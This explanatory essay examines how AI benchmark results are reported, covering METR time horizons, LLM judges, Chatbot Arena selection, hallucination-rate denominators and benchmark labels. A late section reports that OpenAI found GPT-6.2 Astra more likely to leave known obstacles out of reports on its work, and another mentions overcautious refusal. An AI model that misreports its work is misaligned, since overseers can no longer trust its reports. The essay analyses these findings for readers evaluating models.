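The simple formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4, it gives an interval that reaches 102%. Wilson's method, which works better near the ends of the scale, gives about 87% to 99.6%.

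If the evaluator asks each question once, the standard error reflects both the choice of questions and chance differences between runs. Repeating the test and averaging the results reduces only the error that comes from differences between runs. For a model with a 90% chance of solving each question, five runs would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to about 1. The standard error would stay at 2.1 points if the model always solved the same 90% of the questions and failed the rest.

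Real models fall somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports how GPT-5 did on software tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula doesn't account for the prompt, because every question usually comes with the same instructions. It also assumes the grading is correct, which is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but less so for essays.

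### Judges that give different verdicts on identical answers

When a question has no single right answer, evaluators often have a language model grade the responses. To get consistent verdicts, they use one fixed version of the model and set its temperature to zero, which should make it choose the same words each time. Ayyagari (2026) tested whether these precautions work in *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

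Ten models each answered the prompts from three benchmarks once. Four judges then graded those same answers ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with a fixed reference answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer out of ten. The flip rate is how often two runs by the same judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison.

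| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 7.64 |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, which were probably mostly close calls, any two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

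Most of this noise cancels out over hundreds of prompts. When Gemini was the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in every run. But Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which were nearly tied in the middle of the table, changed places in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was a less consistent judge, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

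Ayyagari then used a method called the bootstrap to estimate how many neighbouring ranks reflected a real difference. Software drew a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, picked one of the ten verdicts for each and recalculated the scores. It did this 20,000 times. If the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the trials, Ayyagari counted the pair as unresolved. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2.

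Inconsistent judging caused very little of this uncertainty. When Ayyagari repeated the calculation as if each judge were perfectly consistent, the number of unresolved pairs usually stayed the same and never fell by more than one. The main problem was the limited number of prompts, so adding prompts would do more to separate models with similar scores than asking the same judge again.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 put about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. Gemini may favour its own answers, but a length limit had also cut some answers short, and the judges may have treated those differently. The judges' MT-Bench averages differed by almost two points out of ten, so an MT-Bench score means little unless the reader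 knows which judge gave it.

All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and none is a current frontier model, so today's flip rates could be higher or lower. Haiku was about 40 times as consistent as Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard, which suggests no single correction would work for every judge.

### Picking the best of several tries

Chance also inflates a score when someone chooses the highest of several. If a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and gives each its own 198-question test, the ten scores will average about 90%. The highest will typically be about 93%, because the best of ten draws lies about one and a half standard errors above the average. If the developer publishes only that score, the model will typically look about three points more accurate than it is. Adding "± 4.2" doesn't fix this, because the interval is centred too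 high.

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies had tested several private versions of a model there and published only the result they wanted. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them.

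LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could test models before release and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. It also objected to the team's simulation, which treated the private versions as equally good. Real versions differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is partly picking a better model.

That is a fair point, but it doesn't remove the bias. The version with the highest score is likely to be both better and luckier than the others. The two identical copies show that luck alone could move a model past several rivals. A leaderboard can separate quality from luck by discarding the votes a developer used to choose a version and scoring that version on new votes. Otherwise, readers need to know how many versions the developer tried, which a published score doesn't show.

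### METR's five-hour estimate

METR's chart of "time horizons" is probably the best-known case of a wide margin of error disappearing. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For some tasks, it relies on an expert's estimate. The model also attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

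P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so its upper end was about 11 times its lower end. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tasks at random. Only 14 of the 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, so the upper end depended heavily on which of those 14 were drawn.

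By then the chart had a very large audience. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the chart to Moore's law. They also say the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report.

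Some coverage left out much more than the margin of error. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of software tasks models complete with a 50% success rate was doubling at that pace, which isn't the same as AI becoming twice as good.

In January 2026 METR published a clarification by one of the original paper's main authors, who wrote that people were overstating the precision of the estimates and drawing conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. The author had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models attempt similar tasks, but it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

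The clarification also corrected several misreadings:

- A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for five hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.
- The figure applies mainly to software and research tasks. Horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- Users can't safely hand over every task below the horizon, since some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

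A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In March, METR (2026) examined its estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

The same analysis showed how much the fitted curve can affect the result. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Most other reasonable ways of fitting the data also gave shorter horizons, but they stayed inside the published interval.

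### Witkin's critique

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart can't be fixed. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and no model in its original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin found that 11 of the 35 task families he could check in METR's largest set had public solutions, which models might have memorized.

His main objection concerns the human times. METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, about three per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which gave them some reason to go slowly, though it also paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders on problems from METR's code. The published intervals don't account for any error in these times.

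METR didn't comment before the article appeared, but its posts address several of these points. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply very good at the kind of optimization problem that some of them involve.

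METR also confirmed that its intervals leave out noise in the human times. It estimated that about 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated, for the same reason that the best of ten scores is too high. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

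Witkin is therefore right that the hours are uncertain in ways the interval doesn't show. METR tells readers to think of its tasks as work for a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would often be much faster.

Witkin is less convincing about the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. He replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves the most time. METR's January figures put the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, at 320 minutes, a doubling about every five months. If METR had overstated the long tasks fivefold and the short ones not at all, the doubling time would be nearly eight months, which is much slower than the chart suggests but still very fast.

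A newer reanalysis supports this distinction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026), ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in human times to METR's calculations. The models' intervals widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Random error in the human times therefore seems less serious than Witkin expected. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would still change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The analysis also couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.

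### Have the intervals narrowed?

METR narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but its tests then became too easy for newer models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval for Opus 4.6 that is wider than ever. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

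| Model and date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 5.5 |

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published a new version of the task set on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should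 narrow the intervals for models like Opus 4.6, but the newest models may already be near the limit of the new set.

The update's headline figure is again a single length of time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That wording leaves out the margin of error and the success rate, so a manager could easily conclude that the model can be trusted with a week's work.

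### What a wide interval still shows

Readers who learn that a score is noisy may make the opposite mistake and ignore it. A model that scored 92% against its rival's 90% has about a three in four chance of being the better one, if there is no other reason to favour either. That is weak evidence, but a buyer who can't test the models should still pick the higher scorer if they are equal in price and everything else.

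METR couldn't say whether Opus 4.5's horizon was closer to three hours or seven, but the data left little doubt that it was far ahead of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on these tasks. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5, 1 hour 49 minutes, was almost seven times the upper end of its interval for GPT-4, 16 minutes.

METR's estimate of the trend is more precise than its estimate for any single model. In January METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, or roughly 20% either way. Random errors for individual models partly cancel out, and the horizons cover such a wide range that a twofold error in one of them hardly changes the slope. METR pointed out that the trend would be about the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

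Errors that affect many models in the same direction don't cancel out. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

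## What does a score mean once its definition is gone?

A margin of error shows how much a score might vary, but to interpret the score, a reader also has to know which ability the test measures and, if the score is a percentage, what it is a percentage of. Announcements and news stories often leave out these details, perhaps because familiar words such as "reasoning" and "hallucination" seem to need no explanation.

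### One coding test, several labels

The people who build a benchmark usually say what it measures, but a company that uses it can describe it differently. To see how often this happens, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They classified each of the 231 benchmarks they found by what its makers claimed it measured, then compared that with the model developers' descriptions.

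LiveCodeBench consists of programming competition problems, and its makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. (This percentage must cover only the announcements that mention LiveCodeBench, since even the most popular benchmark appeared in only 46.8% of those analyzed.) DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of "reasoning", and DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it as evidence of how well a model works as an agent. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

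Some of these labels are defensible, since solving hard programming problems requires reasoning. But a reader who sees only a bar marked "reasoning" can't tell that the test was all programming. If another company's "reasoning" bar comes from a mathematics competition, the two scores aren't comparable, even though the bars have the same label.

Readers often can't make up for a missing definition by comparing scores on the same test. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. These counts weight obscure and famous benchmarks equally, so they make the field look more fragmented than it does to a reader who mostly sees the famous ones. But even the fifteenth most common benchmark appeared in just 16% of announcements.

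Developers increasingly create the benchmarks as well as label the results. Across the whole dataset, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry. For benchmarks that were new in 2025 and featured by Western developers, the share was 64.5%. OpenAI featured ten benchmarks it had created.

One researcher did the classifying and the other two reviewed it, so some categories could reasonably be different. The study also left out model cards and technical papers, where a developer may describe a test more carefully than in the announcement.

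### What "general knowledge" contains

Nearly three-quarters of the announcements featured at least one of five popular tests that Baack and colleagues group under "general knowledge application". The table shows what the questions in these tests are about, and its middle column adds up the subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Test | Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | Some of the subjects |
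|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 82% (including medicine) | Mathematics 41%, humanities and social science 9% |
| MMMU | 49% | Engineering 26%, medicine 17%, art and design 11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | Mathematics 11%, law 9%, philosophy 4%, history 3% |
| MMLU | 33% | Humanities 23%, social sciences 21% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that these tests are presented as measuring general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover technical subjects. Whether "mostly" is right depends on how the tests are weighted. The technical share averages about 62% across the five tests in the table, but only about 42% of all 42,208 questions combined are technical, because the biggest tests are also the broadest and GPQA Diamond has just 198 questions. Announcements normally give one score per test, whatever its size, so the 62% is closer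 to what readers encounter.

A history teacher can learn very little from a high score on GPQA Diamond. Its makers wanted questions for experiments in "scalable oversight" (research into how people can check answers they couldn't have worked out themselves), rather than a test of general knowledge.

The word "reasoning" is hardly clearer than "general". All five tests distinguish it from knowledge, but Baack and colleagues found that none defines the difference. MMLU-Pro was designed to emphasize reasoning more than the older MMLU did, by adding six plausible wrong options to each question and including more college-level problems. Those changes make a test harder, but a student could still fail a college-level chemistry question because they don't know the chemistry. The review of 445 benchmark papers found that contested definitions are common elsewhere too.

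### Do tests with the same label agree?

If two tests both measure reasoning, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. The two tests should also agree more with each other than with a test of something else, such as bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of abilities and 39 of safety.

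They first read how each benchmark's makers described it and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Finally, they compared the correlations for same-label pairs with those for different-label pairs. They dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the rankings depended heavily on how the models formatted their answers.

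The ability benchmarks agreed well with others that had the same label. Except for summarization, they often agreed just as well with benchmarks that had a different label. For example, a model's rank on one "knowledge" test predicted its rank on a "reasoning" test about as well as it predicted its rank on another knowledge test.

The team found the same pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, it hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest with the kind of formula CAISI used to give GLM-5.2 a single capability number. It compared predictions that assumed a single ability for both benchmarks with predictions that assumed a separate ability for each. It scored them by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assuming separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark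 tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. So if anything, a reasoning test had slightly more in common with a knowledge test than with another reasoning test.

Similar rankings on knowledge and reasoning tests don't prove that the two are the same thing in AI models. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and large models tend to be better at everything. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 18, spelling and sprinting would also produce similar rankings, because older pupils are better at both. Among pupils of the same age, the two rankings might have little in common. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Choosing between two frontier models is like comparing pupils of the same age, so the difference between a knowledge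 score and a reasoning score may still matter to a buyer.

Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content, often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other. The model called "the least biased" in a headline could easily have been a different one if the evaluator had picked another bias test. The tests may be sound and still disagree, because "bias" covers both stereotypes about who is strong and unequal predictions about who earns a high salary, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Broad labels can also create disagreement that narrower ones would avoid, much as merging fact-checkers' ratings changed how often the fact-checkers seemed to disagree.

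One pair of safety labels, "refusal" and "over-refusal", worked as intended. A model that refuses every request does well on refusal tests, so researchers created over-refusal tests to measure how often models turn down harmless requests. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, and the evidence that the two labels measure separate abilities was clearer than for any other pair (the AUC rose by 0.062). A report that gives only the refusal score makes an overcautious model look safe.

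Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. They compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free text that software checks against a fixed answer, and free text that an AI model judges. Sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. One multiple-choice refusal test produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of the free-text refusal tests.

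The most troubling case is BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have misread the passage. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. So when a company announces progress on bias, its model may mainly have become better at reading.

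### 88% of what?

Even researchers who study benchmarks can use the wrong denominator. Baack and colleagues write that 41.7% of the 15 most popular benchmarks test mathematics, but they list ten such benchmarks, which is two-thirds of 15. They could give a benchmark several labels, and ten is 41.7% of the 24 labels they assigned. The ten include GPQA Diamond, although by their own count it has no mathematics questions.

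A much better-known example is the "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Most people would take a hallucination rate to be the share of a model's answers that are false. Artificial Analysis defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

This rate excludes the questions that the model got right. It shows how often the model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one, so it measures overconfidence. To find the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, a reader has to multiply the rate by the share of questions it didn't get right.

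In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. The share of all questions it got wrong was therefore

(1 − 0.53) × 0.88 = 0.47 × 0.88 ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 53 right and 41 wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other six. That is still a lot of errors, but less than half of what "88%" suggests.

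We can check this against the test's main score, the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counted as zero. Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of the questions right and had an index of 13, so it should have got about 53 − 13 = 40% wrong, which matches, allowing for rounding.

The same arithmetic changes how Gemini compares with its rivals of the time. The first two hallucination rates below come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus is calculated from its accuracy and its index of 4.8.

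| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave only slightly more wrong answers than Grok 4 and many more right ones, but its hallucination rate makes it look far worse. Claude really was more cautious than either, but it also answered fewer questions correctly.

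Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, those it did not answer correctly. For a highly accurate model, these are mostly obscure. Gemini 3 Pro had the same 88% rate as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was more accurate, so the rate applied to fewer questions and its users would have seen fewer wrong answers.

### How the rate fared in the news

The Decoder's headline said, accurately, that hallucination rates "remain high", and it didn't lead readers to misread a number. The article explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance. But it defined the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts", which, read literally, would always be 100%.

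The real definition also exposes a probable mistake in the article, which gives GPT-5.1 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Those figures would mean that about 49% of its answers were wrong and that its index was about −10, but the article lists GPT-5.1 as one of only four models with a positive index. At least one of the figures must be wrong or belong to another version of the model.

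A month later, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that a smaller Google model had a rate of 91%, and explained that this doesn't mean 91% of the model's answers are false. The article also embedded a social media post that quoted the 91% without defining it and asked whether anyone could use the model "for anything serious". The post named the test correctly, so the name alone was evidently not enough to prevent alarm. TechRadar's explanation went a little too far in describing the wrong answers as "entirely fictional", since an answer counts as wrong on the test whether the model invented it or misremembered something real.

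Naming the test isn't enough to identify a winner, because one test can report several measures. In the AA-Omniscience results that Artificial Analysis was showing in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%), Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate (17%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the highest index (33). OpenAI, xAI and Google could each have accurately announced that their model led the test.

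Without an accuracy score, readers can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November 2026 how many questions the model got wrong. If it got half the questions right, it got about 30% wrong, and if it got 70% right, it got about 18% wrong.

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. The summary of *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a story from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), lists a rising hallucination rate among developers' complaints about GPT-6.2. Suppose a model's rate rises from 50% to 59% while its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%. Its wrong answers then fall from 30% of all questions to about 24%. Users see fewer errors even though the new model is more overconfident when it doesn't know something.

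OpenAI also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Fortune reported that the company's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave it as 4.2% and later that day as 2%. The difference between 2% and 59% almost certainly comes more from the questions and definitions than from the models. If a model answers 96 of 100 everyday questions correctly, gets two wrong and says that it doesn't know the other two, its hallucination rate is 2% when the denominator is all 100 questions, and 50% under Artificial Analysis's definition.

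### Twice as likely as what?

On November 17, 2026, the software news site The New Stack reported in a headline that OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra was "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, pointed out that the headline omits which model Astra was compared with. It also leaves out how often either model hid a failure.

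The comparison was probably with GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's safety overview. According to the overview, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. "Hide" is a stronger word than "omit", though leaving out an obstacle that the model knows about is serious either way.

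Mowshowitz relays this point from the overview without rates, so readers can't tell whether the doubling is trivial or alarming. If the rate went from 0.5% to 1%, a team that gives the model 1,000 tasks would get five more misleading reports. If it went from 20% to 40%, the team would get 200 more, and it would be unwise to accept any report without checking it. The natural place to look for the rates is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

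A rate of hidden failures also depends on its denominator, which could be all tasks or only the failed ones. Suppose the older model fails at 20% of its tasks and hides 10% of those failures, while the newer one fails at 10% and hides 20%. The newer model is twice as likely to hide a failure when it fails, but both models hide failures in 2% of all tasks.

Test conditions can raise or lower the rates. An evaluator studying this behavior may give the model only tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a missing file, because the model has no failure to hide when a task goes smoothly. This is sensible for comparing two models, but the resulting rate would be much higher than the rate in ordinary work. The number of tasks matters too, since a doubling from two hidden failures to four could easily be due to chance.

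Ratios are especially unstable when the rates are low. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first reported hallucination rates of 12.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for Astra, then changed them within an afternoon to 9.4% and 2%. The ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7, even though the gap between them shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

A ratio may carry over better than a rate from the test to real work. If obstacles are ten times rarer in an office than in the test, both models will hide far fewer failures there, but one may still hide about twice as many as the other. A team that already knows how often GPT-6 Astra misreported its work could double that figure to get a rough forecast for the new model, but readers without that figure can't. Owen advises them to run the tests themselves and read the changed code before accepting it. These checks are sensible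 whatever the rate is, but how much time to spend on them depends on it.

### Why metrics still need short names

A metric needs a name because writers can't repeat "incorrect answers divided by all answers that were not fully correct" every time they mention the hallucination rate. A fixed name also lets people follow the same quantity from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis prints the full definition under each of its hallucination rate charts, and both The Decoder and TechRadar tried to explain it, so the definition wasn't hard to find. Labels such as "coding" and "reasoning" are useful too, because they help a programmer faced with 30 test results find the relevant ones.

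A short name does little harm when its everyday meaning is close to its definition. Artificial Analysis's "accuracy" is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, which is what most people would guess, so a story that omits the definition loses almost nothing. "Hallucination rate" is misleading without its definition because readers will assume a different denominator. "Bias" also misleads them when the score comes from BBQ, since a model can raise that score by reading more carefully.

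Renaming the hallucination rate wouldn't fully solve the problem with it, because different readers need different numbers. Someone who plans to ask a model factual questions cares most about how often it will answer wrongly, which Gemini 3 Pro did on 41% of this test. Someone deciding whether to trust the model when it sounds sure of an obscure fact cares more about the 88% hallucination rate. "Right on 53%, wrong on 41%" is about as short as "88% hallucination rate", and a reader can work out the third number from those two.

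## What goes wrong when the date, model version and test settings are missing?

Even readers who know exactly what a test measured need to know which model was tested, when, and with what settings. Without those details, a result about one model easily becomes a claim about "AI", and readers apply it to whatever AI they are using when they read it.

### How one model becomes "AI"

*Frontier Lag* illustrates the problem with an invented but realistic example. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. The researchers reported what they found and the newspaper followed the abstract, but a doctor who reads the headline may give up on models that the study never tested.

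The word "AI" makes this worse because the systems it refers to keep changing. A drug trial from 2020 still describes the drug sold today, but someone who reads about "AI" in 2026 thinks of the AI of 2026, even if the researchers ran their test in 2024. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17. A paper that takes a year to publish can easily be several models behind when it appears.

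It takes more evidence to show that AI can't do a task than to show that it can. If one model diagnoses a set of cases correctly, some AI can do it, but if one model fails, we know only that this model failed with these settings. To show that AI in general can't do the task, researchers would have to test the best models available, with settings that let them perform well, and the conclusion would hold only for that date. Claims of success can mislead too, since a patient using a free chatbot may get much worse answers than a frontier model gave in a study.

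Small disadvantages in the test settings can add up. *Frontier Lag* points out that if nine features of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning effort, each independently reduced a model's performance by 5%, the model would keep only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its performance. If each reduced it by 10%, the model would keep 39%. Real settings aren't independent. For example, extra reasoning can partly make up for simpler surrounding software. The figures therefore illustrate how the losses compound, but don't estimate how much real studies understate a model's performance.

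### How far behind are the models in published studies?

The audit behind *Frontier Lag* began with 112,303 papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers. To qualify, a paper had to test at least one named language model on a practical task, in a field such as medicine, law or coding, and report a numerical result.

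The researchers measured how far each paper's model was from the frontier using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they found or estimated the test date, then calculated the difference in score between the paper's highest-scoring model and the highest-scoring model publicly available on that date.

Across the 12,668 papers in this analysis, the median gap between the model tested and the best one was 10.45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points on the same index. At that pace, the typical paper tested a model about a year behind the best one, though part of the 7.9-point difference is because Opus is a larger class of model than Sonnet. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45).

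Researchers can fall behind by testing an old model or by testing the cheaper of two new ones, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available. The audit found evidence of both. It cites a study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues of 11,628 medical papers, which also found a growing lag. That study measured the time from the release of the newest model named in a paper to the paper's publication, so it supports the trend but doesn't confirm the size of the gap.

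Many papers give readers little help in spotting the lag. Only 18.4% of the full texts dated the test, and only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). This estimate is corrected for errors by the language model that classified the abstracts. Without the correction, the odds of such a claim rose by 23% a year, enough to raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year.

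### Does the audit meet its own standard?

The audit's headline figure depends heavily on dates that the researchers had to estimate. Only 746 of the 12,668 papers (about 6%) both stated when the test took place and used a model with an index score. The median gap in those papers was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure, or about four months of progress at Anthropic's pace.

The estimated dates may be too late. If researchers tested a model in January but the audit assumed July, the audit would count six months of progress by other models as part of the gap. At Anthropic's pace, that would add about five points. An average error of eight months would explain the whole difference between 3.52 and 10.45, and delays of that length are common in academic publishing.

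The 746 papers may also be unrepresentative, because researchers who record the date of a test are probably more careful in general and may be more likely to choose a recent model. If so, 3.52 would be too low for the literature as a whole. The true median could lie anywhere between the two figures, so the safest conclusion is that published studies lag behind the frontier by an uncertain amount.

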